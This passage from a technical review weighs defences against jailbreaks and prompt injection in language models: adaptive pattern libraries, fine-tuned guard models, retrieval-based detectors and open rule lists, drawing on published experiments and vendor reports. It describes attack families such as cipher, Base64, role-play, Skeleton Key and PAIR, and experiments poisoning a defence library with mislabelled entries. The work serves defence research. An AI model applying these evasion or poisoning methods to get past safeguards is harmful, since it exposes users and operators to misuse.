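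Near-copies also did damage in the CaseLaw experiments, where they took up places in the vote. Here they probably crowd out other patterns the model could have used. They may also undermine the repairs. If the loop narrows one pattern but three near-copies keep the old wording, those copies can still cause the false alarm.

"Adversarial learning" covers the whole offline loop, including the hard benign examples, the revisions and the rollback, so the ablation can't separate the effect of the generated attacks from that of the benign examples. The benign examples are the more obvious explanation for the lower false positive rate. Xiang and colleagues also didn't test the system without rollback, so the value of rollback is unknown.

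Without model analysis, the system blocks a case only when it closely matches the library. This setup had the lowest false positive rate in the table but missed more than half of the attacks on TrustAgent, so the refined patterns are not enough on their own at this threshold. EDDF also did badly when a threshold alone decided the verdict.

### How much the generated cases contribute

In their ablations, Ni and colleagues removed the library altogether and found that having one helped, mostly by reducing false alarms. Xiang and colleagues kept a library in all of theirs but varied how well the system had maintained it, and their results suggest that thinning and revising the entries matters a good deal.

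There is weaker evidence that the practice attacks themselves help. Removing them from ShieldLearner raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 1.95 points, while removing the whole loop from ALRPHFS raised it by 12.83. This may be partly because ALRPHFS started with fewer examples, only the unsafe part of 569 interactions compared with ShieldLearner's 858 jailbreaks, and so had more to gain from extra cases. But the 12.83 points also include the effect of everything else in the ALRPHFS loop. Neither paper compared generated attacks with the same number of additional real ones, so it is unclear whether making the cases harder helps or just having more of them.

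A system can also learn from attacks that succeed in use instead of generating its own. The system in Hu and Hooi (2026), *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, starts with an empty memory. After each answer, the model rates the answer's harmfulness. If the score is high enough, the model writes a rule that describes how the prompt disguised its request but leaves out the topic. The system discards rules that repeat an existing one, stores at most four for each type of attack and applies at most two to a new prompt.

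With Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the attack success rate fell close to zero after the first batch of 20 attacks. But each test used a single family of attacks, so every later prompt was disguised in the same general way as those in the first batch. The method can also learn from an attack only after it succeeds. And if the model's first check labels an attack as harmless, the system writes no rule, even when the answer is harmful.

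Hu and Hooi report that refusals of harmless prompts did not increase as the memory grew, whereas ShieldLearner's FPR rose as it learned from more attacks. This may be partly because their system selects which rules to give the model, while ShieldLearner gives it every rule for every prompt. When Hu and Hooi included every rule in their own system, more attacks succeeded, which they attribute to the model no longer having a clear signal about which rules applied.

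The tests of ShieldLearner and ALRPHFS used fixed sets of cases, but a real attacker can respond to each change in the defence. *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this over four rounds. An attacking model tried to get harmful answers to HarmBench requests, and a defending model wrote new rules after each successful attack. The system then tested the rules on harmless queries to check that they did not block too much.

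The defence stopped none of the attacks at first and 45% in the last round. The average number of turns that a successful attack needed rose from 1.50 to 11.09. Huang and colleagues also reran the attacks from earlier rounds, and the newer rules stopped more of them than the older rules had, while the false positive rate stayed very low.

A standard benchmark would have shown little of this. On JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests, the defence blocked 96% before the first round and 99% after the last.

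## Updating a library as new attacks appear

When a new jailbreak appears, a developer may have only a few examples of it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for this situation, RapidResponseBench. It provides a few successful attacks for updating a defence, then tests the defence on new attacks of the same kind. The benchmark's models date from 2023 and 2024, but later researchers have reused its data.

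### One example of each attack

The benchmark has six attack strategies, including hiding a request inside a task such as completing a table, leading up to it over several turns, and writing it in a cipher. Each strategy also has an altered version, such as one with a different cipher, to imitate an attacker who adapts a known method. The training attacks, the test attacks and the altered attacks each use a different set of 100 requests from AdvBench.

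Peng and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to write variants of each attack, because a defence can learn little from one example. The model summarised the attack's strategy, then applied it to a different harmful request. The researchers made 1,000 attempts per strategy and tested five ways of using the results.

| Response | What the update does |
|---|---|
| Text rules | A model writes regular expressions that match the attacks |
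| Embedding classifier | A logistic regression learns to separate attacks from harmless prompts |
| Few-shot guard | A guard model reads the five stored attacks closest to the new prompt |
| Defence prompt | A model writes safety reminders, and the program adds one to each new prompt |
| Fine-tuned guard | Training adjusts the weights of the guard model |

With one example of each attack strategy, fine-tuning cut the average attack success rate (ASR) by a factor of more than 240 on the same strategies and more than 15 on altered ones. Text rules cut it by a factor of more than 15 on the same strategies. But the rules and the embedding classifier lost more of their effectiveness on altered attacks than the two guards did.

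The variants helped the fine-tuned guard most. Its ASR over both kinds of test was 12% without variants and about 1.3% with 1,000 attempts per strategy. Variants roughly halved the ASRs of the rules and the embedding classifier. Peng and colleagues trained the guard without variants on repeated copies of the original example, keeping the training set just as large, so the guard's improvement came from variety rather than extra training.

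The evidence on false alarms is weaker. Fine-tuning the guard only slightly increased refusals of harmless prompts, but the training and test prompts both came from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Automatic filters had removed inappropriate content from these conversations, so few of the prompts would have been harmless ones that look harmful.

### Retraining or adding entries

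These results favour retraining, but the few-shot guard was a weak example of a pattern library. It used Llama Guard 2, which was not trained to use retrieved attacks, whereas Class-RAG's classifier was trained to use retrieved examples. The few-shot guard's library also had no harmless entries. (A few-shot guard did badly in the EDDF comparison too.) The experiment is better evidence against relying on text rules or a simple embedding classifier than against libraries in general.

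It also weakens the argument that libraries are much faster to update. The Class-RAG paper estimates that retraining takes days to weeks, but Peng and colleagues fine-tuned their guard with a single pass through 10,000 to 12,000 prompts, adjusting only a small set of added weights. Most of the delay probably comes from collecting examples and testing the new version, and a careful developer would also test a changed library. Libraries are still easier to correct, because an operator can find and delete a bad entry, while undoing one thing a model learned in fine-tuning usually means going back to an earlier version.

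Either kind of update comes after the first attacks have succeeded. Peng and colleagues assume that the provider can recognise successful jailbreaks afterwards, and point out that a quick response suits misuse that requires many exchanges. The update may come too late if a single answer can cause serious harm.

### How many examples a new attack needs

Safety Context Retrieval, the 2025 system by Chen and colleagues, updates a library without retraining. The library starts with 50,000 plain harmful requests from WildJailbreak, each with a refusal. When a developer identifies a new attack, the system applies it to other harmful requests and stores the results, again with refusals. For each new prompt, the system retrieves the four closest entries and shows them to the protected model, which answers or refuses without a verdict from a separate model.

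The number of examples in the library and the number the model reads both matter. Storing 8 to 16 examples was enough for the search to find the right type of attack in two of three cases. The exception was an attack that translates the request into another language, partly because the library already contained some multilingual prompts. Chen and colleagues report that having the model read four examples brought the average ASR below 10% in a preliminary study.

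The full system, with 100 stored examples per attack, gave uneven results on three small models from 2023 and 2024. The average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 13.3% to 0% for the translation attack and from 58.3% to 9.7% for ReNeLLM, which hides requests inside other tasks. For Skeleton Key, which asks the model to add a warning instead of refusing, the average ASR fell from 53.4% to 20.4%.

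Retrieval was nearly perfect for Skeleton Key, so most of the remaining failures probably occurred even though the model had the right examples. Qwen, one of the three models, still complied with 32.6% of these attacks, compared with 42.9% without a defence. Adding entries can't fix this if the model doesn't follow them. Retrieving four examples instead of two reduced the average attack success rate for Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM only from 18.5% to 16.2%. Small differences may be noise, since two of the paper's tables give different rates, 15% and 21%, for Qwen on ReNeLLM with four examples.

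Every prompt, even a harmless one, comes with four examples of refusals. Chen and colleagues checked for side effects with programming, maths and exam questions, and average scores hardly fell. None of these questions look like jailbreaks, so the test does not show whether the system refuses more harmless prompts that do. On the exam questions, running time rose from 48.9 to 81.4 seconds and memory use nearly doubled, mainly because the embedding model was about as large as the model it protected.

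Chen and colleagues argue that their method is more robust than the approach in *Rapid Response*, but they did not test a fine-tuned guard. Their experiments therefore don't show whether adding entries works as well as retraining.

### Spotting unfamiliar prompts

The systems above need someone to notice a new attack. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to automate this step in *AdaptiveGuard*. They worked with Transurban, a toll-road company whose customer service assistant receives mostly short questions in plain English. Many jailbreaks look different from these questions, so AdaptiveGuard treats an unusual prompt as a possible new attack.

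AdaptiveGuard is a small guard model based on GPT-2, with 137 million parameters, and it learns by changing its weights. It measures how unusual a prompt is by its Mahalanobis distance from the training prompts:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is a list of numbers from inside the model that represents the prompt, μ is the average for a group of training prompts, and Σ describes how widely the numbers vary and how they vary together. With only one number per prompt, the formula gives the distance from the average in standard deviations. If the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, a prompt at 16 has a distance of 3. If the standard deviation is 6, the distance is 1. The program calculates the prompt's distance to the safe and unsafe groups, and flags the prompt if the smaller distance exceeds a threshold.

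The test used 1,050 jailbreaks of ten types and 954 prompts that were not jailbreaks, some safe and some plainly harmful. The detector found 95.5% of the jailbreaks with a precision of 96.8%, which implies that it also flagged about 33 of the other prompts, or 3.5%. The jailbreaks may not have been entirely new to the detector, which Yang and colleagues had trained on 17,176 jailbreaks from another dataset.

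They then updated the model one flagged jailbreak at a time and tested it on 50 others of the same type. It reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, while Llama Guard models trained the same way needed four. The slowest case took 38 updates. Prompts encoded in Base64 or translated into Zulu were among the hardest to learn, and the model often levelled off at a lower detection rate on them. Each update took 0.6 seconds, which again suggests that computation is not what slows retraining.

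Yang and colleagues also updated one model on all ten attacks in sequence, and it detected every test prompt. But they tested each attack right after updating the model on it, so this result does not show that the model could still detect the earlier attacks at the end.

AdaptiveGuard's update stream contained only jailbreaks that the detector had correctly flagged, and no harmless but unusual prompts, such as an innocent role-play or a question in Zulu. A model could therefore do well by learning to block anything unusual. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, a model trained only on harmful prompts refused more than half of harmless jailbreak-style prompts, and AdaptiveGuard may have the same problem.

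Yang and colleagues tested the updated model on the 954 ordinary prompts to check that the updates had not damaged its other abilities. Its median F1 was 85%, but the paper doesn't specify which class this score describes. If it describes the unsafe class, the result is less reassuring, because 640 of the prompts were unsafe and a filter that blocked all 954 would have a precision of 67%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 80%.

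### Separate memories for attacks and harmless prompts

*Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection* (Leng, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) describes MAAG, a detector that stores both attacks and harmless prompts as it runs. It represents each prompt by a language model's internal activations instead of using a separate embedding model. To classify a new prompt, MAAG retrieves the closest stored examples, averages the attacks and the harmless prompts separately, and assigns the label of the closer average.

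GPT-4o mini then reviews this first verdict in two roles. In one, it drafts a response to the prompt. In the other, it judges whether the response was appropriate and whether the first verdict was right. If the draft fails this check, the model writes another. The program saves the result in the matching memory so it can use it for later prompts.

MAAG's main results are lower than the 98% accuracy reported in the abstract. Across six attack types, it caught an average of 70% to 93% of attacks, depending on which of five open models supplied the internal numbers. (The paper's own averages of 0.74 to 0.94 appear to mix accuracy with F1.) With two of the models, it caught only 19% of prompts in Zulu. The scores appear to come from a test with no harmless prompts, so they don't measure false alarms, although Leng and colleagues report very few in separate tests that included harmless prompts.

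They also tested the memory and the model review separately, using Llama 2 7B for the memory.

| Version | PAIR | DrAttack | Base64 | Average of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 72% | 55% | 0% | 50% |
| Model review only | 57% | 75% | 88% | 71% |
| Both | 76% | 65% | 60% | 70% |

Leng and colleagues write that detection fell in every case without the memory check, but on average removing the check made no difference. The memory improved detection considerably for PAIR, in which a model keeps rewriting the prompt, but worsened it for DrAttack, which splits up the request, and for Base64. A likely reason is that the reviewing model receives the memory's verdict. The memory labelled every Base64 attack harmless, which may have led the reviewing model to accept some attacks it would otherwise have caught.

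In another experiment, detection improved over ten rounds of attacks when MAAG could update its memory and stayed flat when it could not. This supports storing new cases, but the paper does not report whether the later rounds used new prompts or repeated the old ones.

### A library that collects its own entries

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) automates more of the updating. It has one library of about 2,400 jailbreak prompts, a second of summaries of attack strategies from 30 research papers, and a third of about 900 answers from jailbroken models.

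The system first checks a new prompt against the stored prompts. If it finds no close match, it compares the prompt with the strategies. If the prompt passes both checks, the protected model answers, and the system compares the answer with the stored answers.

New entries come from outside sources and from the system's own mistakes. At regular intervals, a program searches for public jailbreak datasets, chooses among them by likes and downloads, and imports their contents. It also finds new papers on jailbreaks and has a model summarise them. When a prompt passes the first two checks but the answer fails the third, the prompt becomes a candidate for the prompt library.

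With ChatGLM3-6B, a small model from 2023, the system detected 93.9% of attacks, compared with 72.0% for Llama Guard 4. Some of the attacks probably resembled material already in the system's libraries. The prompt library included jailbreaks made with two of the tested methods, GCG and PAIR, as well as a DAN collection. The strategy library included papers on most of the tested methods.

Chang and colleagues started with an empty system and turned off the outside sources to test how well it could learn from its mistakes alone. Its detection rate on prompts rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attacks. Attacks built from a fixed template were easy to learn because new examples closely resembled old ones. The system learned much less about PAIR and TAP, which rewrite each prompt repeatedly and so produce more varied wording.

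The system can add an attack that the prompt checks missed to its library only if the answer check catches it. Among attacks that got a harmful answer from ChatGLM3-6B, the prompt checks missed 13.7%, and the answer check caught only 15.9% of those. About five in six of the missed attacks would therefore never have entered the library.

Storing both prompts and strategies helped against rewording. Chang and colleagues reworded 1,440 attacks until they no longer matched the prompt library or the attempts ran out. About 16% got past that library, but only 3.3% also got past the strategy check. The protection is slow, since the checks on the prompt took 6.8 seconds on average and the check on the answer took another 3.6 seconds.

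### Learning from a live stream

A more realistic simulation sends prompts one at a time and makes the defence judge each prompt before learning from it. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this procedure in *Membrane*, with a library whose entries each describe what to block and which similar requests to allow. They built the library from five attack methods, then sent it a stream of attacks made with a sixth.

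They did this for six methods on each of two benchmarks, one for chat models and one for agents. Learning during the stream clearly improved the combined score in 11 of the 12 cases, but refusals of harmless prompts also rose in 11. The largest improvement was against persuasive prompts aimed at agents, where the attack success rate fell from 73.9% to 34.5% while the false positive rate rose from 5.1% to 17.0%.

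The streams were easier to learn from than real traffic because half the prompts were attacks, and each attack came with a similar harmless request to use in the new entry. The operators of a running service would have to find or write those harmless requests themselves.

### How a wrong label spreads

Automatic updates can turn one mislabelled entry into several. Suppose a system wrongly stores a request for a travel plan as an attack. The next request for a travel plan will resemble that entry, so the system is more likely to flag it. If the system does flag it and stores its own verdicts, the request becomes a second wrong entry, and the two entries may lead the system to flag still more harmless requests.

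Something like the first step happened in GuardrailAgent, which flagged 16 of 1,000 harmless test prompts. One was a request for a one-day tour of Rome. It matched an entry labelled a jailbreak, taken from a public DAN collection, that asked for a travel itinerary with safety advice for solo travellers. Another false alarm came from an entry that asked the model to act as a coding mentor. Chang and colleagues attribute the false alarms to cautious matching, but the printed parts of both entries look harmless, so wrong labels are a simpler explanation. A dataset's popularity, measured by likes and downloads, doesn't show which entries are wrong.

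Generated variants can introduce errors too. Peng and colleagues note that many of their variants were not faithful to the original attack. In one case, the model was supposed to write a request for a bomb but wrote one for a device to warn people of an emergency. The size of the training set suggests that they kept every variant. If the original example has the wrong label, this process could repeat the error in 1,000 variants.

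The systems differ in where they get a new label and how they check it.

| System | Source of the label | Check before use |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Context Retrieval | The system applies a known attack to requests already labelled harmful | A person reviews some additions |
| AdaptiveGuard | The prompt is unlike the training data | The paper describes none |
| MAAG | A model reviews a draft response | New entries wait in short-term memory |
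| GuardrailAgent, imports | The public dataset supplies it | The paper describes none |
| GuardrailAgent, own mistakes | The answer resembles a stored harmful answer | The prompt is first a candidate, but the paper describes no further check |

Safety Context Retrieval has the safest source of examples, because it starts with a request known to be harmful and then disguises it. AdaptiveGuard has the riskiest, because it learns from the prompts it flags. If it flagged harmless prompts at the 3.5% rate implied by its test, and one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, it would flag about 35,000 harmless prompts and 95 attacks in every million. Nearly everything it learned from would be mislabelled unless someone checked the flagged prompts.

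MAAG's short-term memory is meant to prevent contamination. The search ignores new entries until the system promotes them to long-term memory, which it does only for new attacks and "high-quality instances". The paper doesn't define high quality or test the system without this waiting period, so it is unclear whether the wait helps. Hu and Hooi's system writes a rule only after flagging both the prompt and the answer, so a harmless prompt can enter the memory only if both checks are wrong.

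Choi and colleagues measured the damage directly. They built a library from correctly labelled examples, then added wrong entries that described harmless requests as harmful. They added some through the normal learning process and put others straight into the library, to simulate an attacker with access to it. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that the system refused.

| Wrong entries added | Through the learning process | Straight into the library | Straight in, with one-tenth weight |
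|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| 10% | 10.8% | 22.1% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 15.4% | 32.1% | 10.8% |

The opposite error, describing harmful requests as safe, barely raised the ASR, from 2.1% with the clean library to at most 2.5%. This matches the label-swapping experiment with Class-RAG, whose classifier nearly always followed a wrong "unsafe" label but rarely followed a wrong "safe" one. When a model gives the final verdict, contamination seems more likely to cause false alarms than to let attacks through. A library that decides by vote has no model to overrule a wrong "safe" label. Choi and colleagues' system also uses a model to discard irrelevant entries before the verdict, so the same errors would probably do more damage in a simpler library.

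The last column shows the effect of giving unreviewed entries less weight. The program multiplies each entry's similarity by 1 if the entry has been reviewed and by 0.1 if it hasn't. An unreviewed entry with a similarity of 0.95 scores 0.095 and ranks below a reviewed entry with a similarity of 0.5. With this weighting, the search never retrieved a wrong entry in the experiment. A correct entry for a new attack would also get the lower weight until someone reviewed it, so the library would gain protection only as quickly as someone could review its additions.

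## Evidence from running services and maintained tools

Researchers who test a library on a benchmark know which prompts are harmful. Operators of a running service have to find new attacks in ordinary traffic and don't know how many they have missed. Companies publish little about this work, and the most detailed account describes a guard model, not a pattern library.

### A guard model updated in production

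*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese security company Sangfor updates its commercial 1.7-billion-parameter guard model. Sangfor put the starting version, v0, into production on 30 March 2026. The paper follows six update rounds, v1 to v6. Three covered jailbreak techniques: rewriting a request in classical Chinese, role-play, and disguising a request as mathematics. The other three covered harms missing from the training data: false claims about which country a territory belongs to, dangerous safety advice, and help with gambling.

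A round starts when Sangfor's security team confirms a new threat. The team finds jailbreaks through customers, internal exercises, research papers and security forums. New kinds of harm are harder to spot because the wording is ordinary, and most come to light through customers. A program also looks for them by comparing each conversation's embedding with the training data:

novelty = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over the ten closest training examples

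The program keeps a conversation if it is more novel than 99% of the training examples. Even if traffic looked exactly like the training data, about one conversation in a hundred would pass. The program therefore groups similar conversations and shows the team only groups of at least 30, so a rare attack may never reach a person.

The team describes the threat and supplies at least 30 examples. Three AI agents then do most of the remaining work:

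- The first writes about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. For a jailbreak technique, it rewrites stored harmful and harmless requests in the new style, and each keeps its label. For a new kind of harm, the harmless examples are all on the same topic, such as advice against gambling.
- The second checks the labels against the team's description, then shows each example to the current guard eight times. It keeps every example that the guard gets wrong even once or is unsure about, plus a smaller number of easy ones.
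- The third trains a new guard on the data from all rounds so far and decides whether to release it.

The third agent releases the new version if its F1 is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If F1 on the new threat is below 90, the first agent writes new data. In all other cases, the guard goes through an extra stage of reinforcement learning that rewards correct labels. After a second failure, people take over. The threshold of 95 is not very strict. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a guard that missed 5% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones would pass.

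### Scores after each round

The table gives F1 on each threat. The last column averages six public test sets that cover general safety screening.

| Version and threat added | Classical Chinese | Territory claims | Safety advice | Gambling | Role-play | Mathematics | Public sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | 72.7 | 21.6 | 61.0 | 52.4 | 84.1 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| v1, classical Chinese | 96.7 | 24.6 | 71.3 | 58.1 | 86.8 | 57.4 | 85.8 |
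| v2, territory claims | 96.1 | 99.0 | 70.0 | 55.5 | 84.8 | 62.9 | 85.2 |
| v3, safety advice | 95.6 | 98.9 | 99.2 | 60.0 | 87.1 | 64.7 | 86.2 |
| v4, gambling | 95.2 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 98.6 | 87.3 | 66.6 | 86.4 |
| v5, role-play | 96.4 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 98.4 | 68.7 | 86.5 |
| v6, mathematics | 96.2 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 98.2 | 97.9 | 97.0 | 86.8 |

Every round fixed detection of its target threat, and no earlier threat's score fell by as much as a point from one version to the next. The average across the six public sets, which the release rule doesn't check, also held up, although one set fell by four points in the gambling round before mostly recovering.

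The scores above 95 are less impressive than they look, because the release decision appears to use the same test sets as the table, and a version that scored lower would have gone back for more training. The starting scores are also hard to interpret. Ming and colleagues write that the test sets contain harmful prompts the deployed guard let through and harmless ones it wrongly flagged, which would lower the starting scores. But v0 caught 97.4% of the harmful role-play prompts, so the sets must also include cases it got right.

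Open guard models from other companies scored between 0 and 27 on the territory claims. These scores are weak evidence of the models' quality, because the harmful examples include prompts that most services outside China would have no reason to block, such as a question about hot pot that assumes Chongqing is in South Korea.

Three other test sets are more independent, since Ming and colleagues took them from published attacks or recreated those attacks. On LogicBreak, which disguises requests as formal logic, v6 caught 85.8% of the attacks, up from 55.6% for v0. Its F1 was higher, at 92.4, because the set contains no harmless prompts and precision is therefore automatically 100%.

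False alarms fell sharply on the two threats for which the paper gives rates. The guard wrongly flagged 66.9% of harmless role-play prompts before the updates and 1.7% after the role-play round. For harmless prompts about gambling and finance, the rate fell from 17.8% to 1.5%. Many of these harmless prompts are hard to tell from harmful ones, so the rate in everyday traffic may be lower, but Ming and colleagues don't report it.

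Two rounds needed the extra reinforcement learning. In the role-play round, this training raised F1 from 93.5 to 98.4 on role-play attacks but lowered it from 73.2 to 68.7 on mathematical disguises, which were not yet in the training data. Evidently, more training on known attacks can make a guard worse at detecting an unfamiliar one.

The selection of examples mainly saved data. Training on all 4,000 examples gave almost the same scores, but training on only the difficult ones lowered F1 on gambling from 98.6 to 90.1. (The paper reports a similar drop for role-play, to 89.4, but that figure repeats the detection rate. The other numbers in the row imply an F1 of about 93.6.)

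Ming and colleagues also ran AdaptiveGuard, which treats unusual prompts as possible attacks. It flagged none of the territory claims or dangerous safety advice, because their wording was not unusual. For the other four threats, it flagged between 20% and 60% of the examples. A trigger that detects only unusual prompts can therefore miss a whole category of harm, however quickly the system learns afterwards.

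### Speed, and what it suggests about libraries

A round took 16 hours, or 24 with the extra training stage, including about two hours of human work. Sangfor's manual process had taken 40 to 90 hours. These times exclude the period before anyone noticed the attack and, apparently, the final release review.

Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, in which the models that write the examples are weak. The paper gives detailed results for only six of the threats, and Ming and colleagues chose those six. The 15 include only threats that someone noticed. The paper describes no group of customers who stayed on the old guard, so it can't show how many more attacks would have succeeded without the updates.

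Sangfor's system is a guard model, so its scores are not evidence that a library would do as well. Ming and colleagues argue that systems that store past attacks generalise weakly to variants, but they didn't test such a system. Their results on old threats are also hard to apply to a library, because a single new entry can change its verdict on similar prompts.

In Sangfor's system, preparation took about ten of the 16 hours and fine-tuning took the other six. Retraining was fairly quick, as it was in RapidResponseBench. The preparation time is more relevant to pattern libraries, because a careful library operator would also have to confirm the threat, write variants and harmless counterparts, and check the labels. Class-RAG's estimate that a fix takes minutes to hours is plausible for adding an entry, but preparing a well-tested set of entries would probably take most of a working day.

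Sangfor still has a person confirm every new threat, partly to make it harder for attackers to feed the system misleading examples. An operator who adds library entries automatically would lose that protection.

### How AI developers update their filters

Among published accounts, Google's comes closest to describing a maintained attack library. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a central catalogue of prompt injections collected from Google's own testers, automated attacks, outside researchers who earn rewards, and public reports. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether it duplicates an existing entry, record its technique and effect, and assign someone to deal with it.

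Google then generates variants of the catalogued attacks and uses them to retrain classifiers and revise the instructions for language models that act as filters. In urgent cases, staff can add a text rule, which takes effect sooner than retraining. In this account, the catalogue supplies training and test data; Gavish doesn't describe a filter that searches it when a request arrives.

Google measures an update by simulating attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with the new defence switched on and off. Ordinary traffic can't provide this comparison, but Gavish gives no detection rates. Google keeps some variants out of training for these tests, but if they come from the same attacks as the training variants, a good result may show only that the filter detects known attacks in new wording.

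OpenAI and Anthropic have given government testers access to unreleased versions of their filters. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to product fixes or changes in enforcement, and others to more training for the classifiers. OpenAI used the jailbreaks the institute found to both improve and test its monitoring, so the test results may overstate how well the monitoring handles other jailbreaks.

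Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company patched several weaknesses but restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, a technique that works for many kinds of harmful request. Adding an entry to a pattern library is also a patch, and it would be a poor remedy for an attack that exploits how the whole system works.

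Anthropic also pays rewards for reports of universal jailbreaks and hires firms to look for signs of them on public forums and black markets. It has drafted a five-level scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks to decide which reports are most urgent. Levels depend on how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many tasks it works for, and how easy it is to use and to find. A library operator with more reports than its reviewers can handle could rank new entries in a similar way.

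The companies' few published figures show the usual trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. Anthropic trained a new classifier after Amazon researchers found a way past the cybersecurity filters of its 2026 model Claude Fable 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

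Other updates make safeguards trigger less often. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a change that cut biology-related fallbacks, in which the system passes a question to a less capable model, by about 85% in the company's tests. Fewer fallbacks make the service more useful, but the reduction alone doesn't show whether more harmful requests now get through. In the system card for the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports fewer false alarms than at Fable 5's launch, although it still accepts some for the sake of caution.

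OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar cycle in which the company reproduces each reported jailbreak, adds a mitigation and tests again. It also reports that the cybersecurity safeguards for its largest GPT-5.6 model block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models. That activity may include a good deal of legitimate security work, and OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can hinder harmless users.

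Counts of blocked requests are weak evidence that a filter has improved. If it blocks 200 attacks one month and 400 the next, it may be better, or attackers may have tried twice as often. An operator could check which by running the old and new filters on the same traffic and having people label the requests that only one of them blocks. But this would miss any attack that both filters allow.

Reviewing a random sample of allowed requests would find some of the attacks a filter misses, but very slowly. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and the filter catches 90% of harmful requests, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 allowed requests to find one missed attack, and far more to tell whether an update had helped.

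### Open rule lists and attack databases

Open tools are easier to check because anyone can run them on a public test set. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tests prompt-shield, an open-source prompt injection detector that Munirathinam also develops. With only its text rules switched on, the tool caught 63.0% of 8,276 attacks from three public collections. The rate ranged from 55.2% to 85.2% across the collections, largely because they contain different kinds of attack.

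| Kind of attack | Average detected | Lowest and highest result |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to send out private data | about 99% | 95.8% to 100% |
| Explicit attempts to override instructions | about 92% | 78.5% to 100% |
| Subtle indirect instructions | about 37% | 11.7% to 75.4% |

Explicit attempts tend to use recognisable phrases, while a subtle injection can look like an ordinary task. Munirathinam concludes that text rules level off at 35 to 45% on subtle indirect attacks. The results vary widely, which suggests that this figure roughly summarises three collections rather than setting a fixed limit. The rules also caught none of the prompts that use an ordinary task to draw out toxic text. Munirathinam considers these prompts outside the tool's scope.

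False alarms varied just as much. The rules flagged 0.9% of 339 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, but 31.8% of 176 harmless tasks for agents. An agent's normal work often includes administrative commands whose wording resembles that of an attack.

The tool also has a pattern library of 187 attack phrases, which it matches approximately so that reworded phrases can still match. On one test set of 60 attacks, adding this library to the rules raised the number caught from 1 to 14, with no false alarms among 56 harmless prompts. On the 339 harmless prompts, however, false alarms rose from 3 to 13. In a small test against an informed attacker, the number of attacks the phrase library caught on its own fell from 19 of 20 to none.

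Munirathinam then tested the rules, the phrase library and a detector of changes in writing style on 50 invented business documents, 30 of which contained an injection. Together, the three methods caught 22 of the 30 and flagged 2 of the 20 harmless documents. The sample is too small to give precise rates, but the tool missed about a quarter of the attacks, which suggests that it needs other defences alongside it.

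LLM Guard, another open tool, combines text rules with severity labels. Open lists also need someone to maintain them. The developers of Rebuff, an early detector, archived the project in May 2025. Anyone still using an abandoned list has to add new attacks themselves.

Munirathinam distributes new attack patterns for prompt-shield through a digitally signed feed, and each installation checks the signature before using an update. The signature protects against tampering in transit, but a pattern mislabelled by the publisher would still pass the check and reach every subscriber.

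## Tests of transfer between threat domains

Collecting and labelling harmful prompts is slow, so a developer with a library for one kind of threat may want to reuse it for another. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have built a library for one threat domain (biological, chemical or cyber) and tested it on another. The closest evidence comes from libraries that researchers moved to new datasets or tasks, and from trained classifiers tested on harms missing from their training data.

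### Class-RAG on outside datasets

Chen and colleagues tested Class-RAG, whose original library came from the CoPro dataset, on two external sets of prompts for image generators. I2P++ combines unsafe prompts from the I2P dataset with photo captions from COCO, a standard image dataset, and they assumed all the captions were safe. Unsafe Diffusion (UD) is much smaller, and they consider it similar to CoPro.

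The table gives AUPRC scores on undistorted prompts. In these results, WPIE, the older moderation model also tested as an embedding model, classifies the prompts itself.

| Detector | I2P++ | UD |
|---|---|---|
| WPIE | 0.361 | 0.949 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned without a library | 0.165 | 0.867 |
| Class-RAG, no retrieved examples | 0.377 | 0.959 |
| Class-RAG, original library | 0.229 | 0.917 |
| Class-RAG, original library plus 1,691 local examples | 0.791 | 0.985 |

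With its original library, Class-RAG did worse than the older model on both sets. The CoPro entries made the classifier worse on UD too, where it scored 0.959 with no retrieved examples and 0.917 with them, so the 0.917 is not evidence of successful transfer. Since this classifier tends to follow unsafe entries, irrelevant ones could raise the scores of harmless prompts.

Class-RAG was more robust than WPIE to distorted text. With its original library, it averaged 0.235 on I2P++ and 0.914 on UD across the original and distorted text, compared with 0.221 and 0.880 for WPIE.

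AUPRC depends partly on the share of unsafe prompts in a dataset, so the gap between 0.229 and 0.917 does not directly measure how far each dataset is from CoPro. A detector that scores prompts at random gets an AUPRC about equal to that share. I2P has 4,703 prompts, so if I2P++ includes them all, about 16% of its 29,717 prompts are unsafe. In that case, the fine-tuned Llama 3, at 0.165, was barely better than random scoring on I2P++, and Class-RAG with its original library was not much better.

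### Adding local examples

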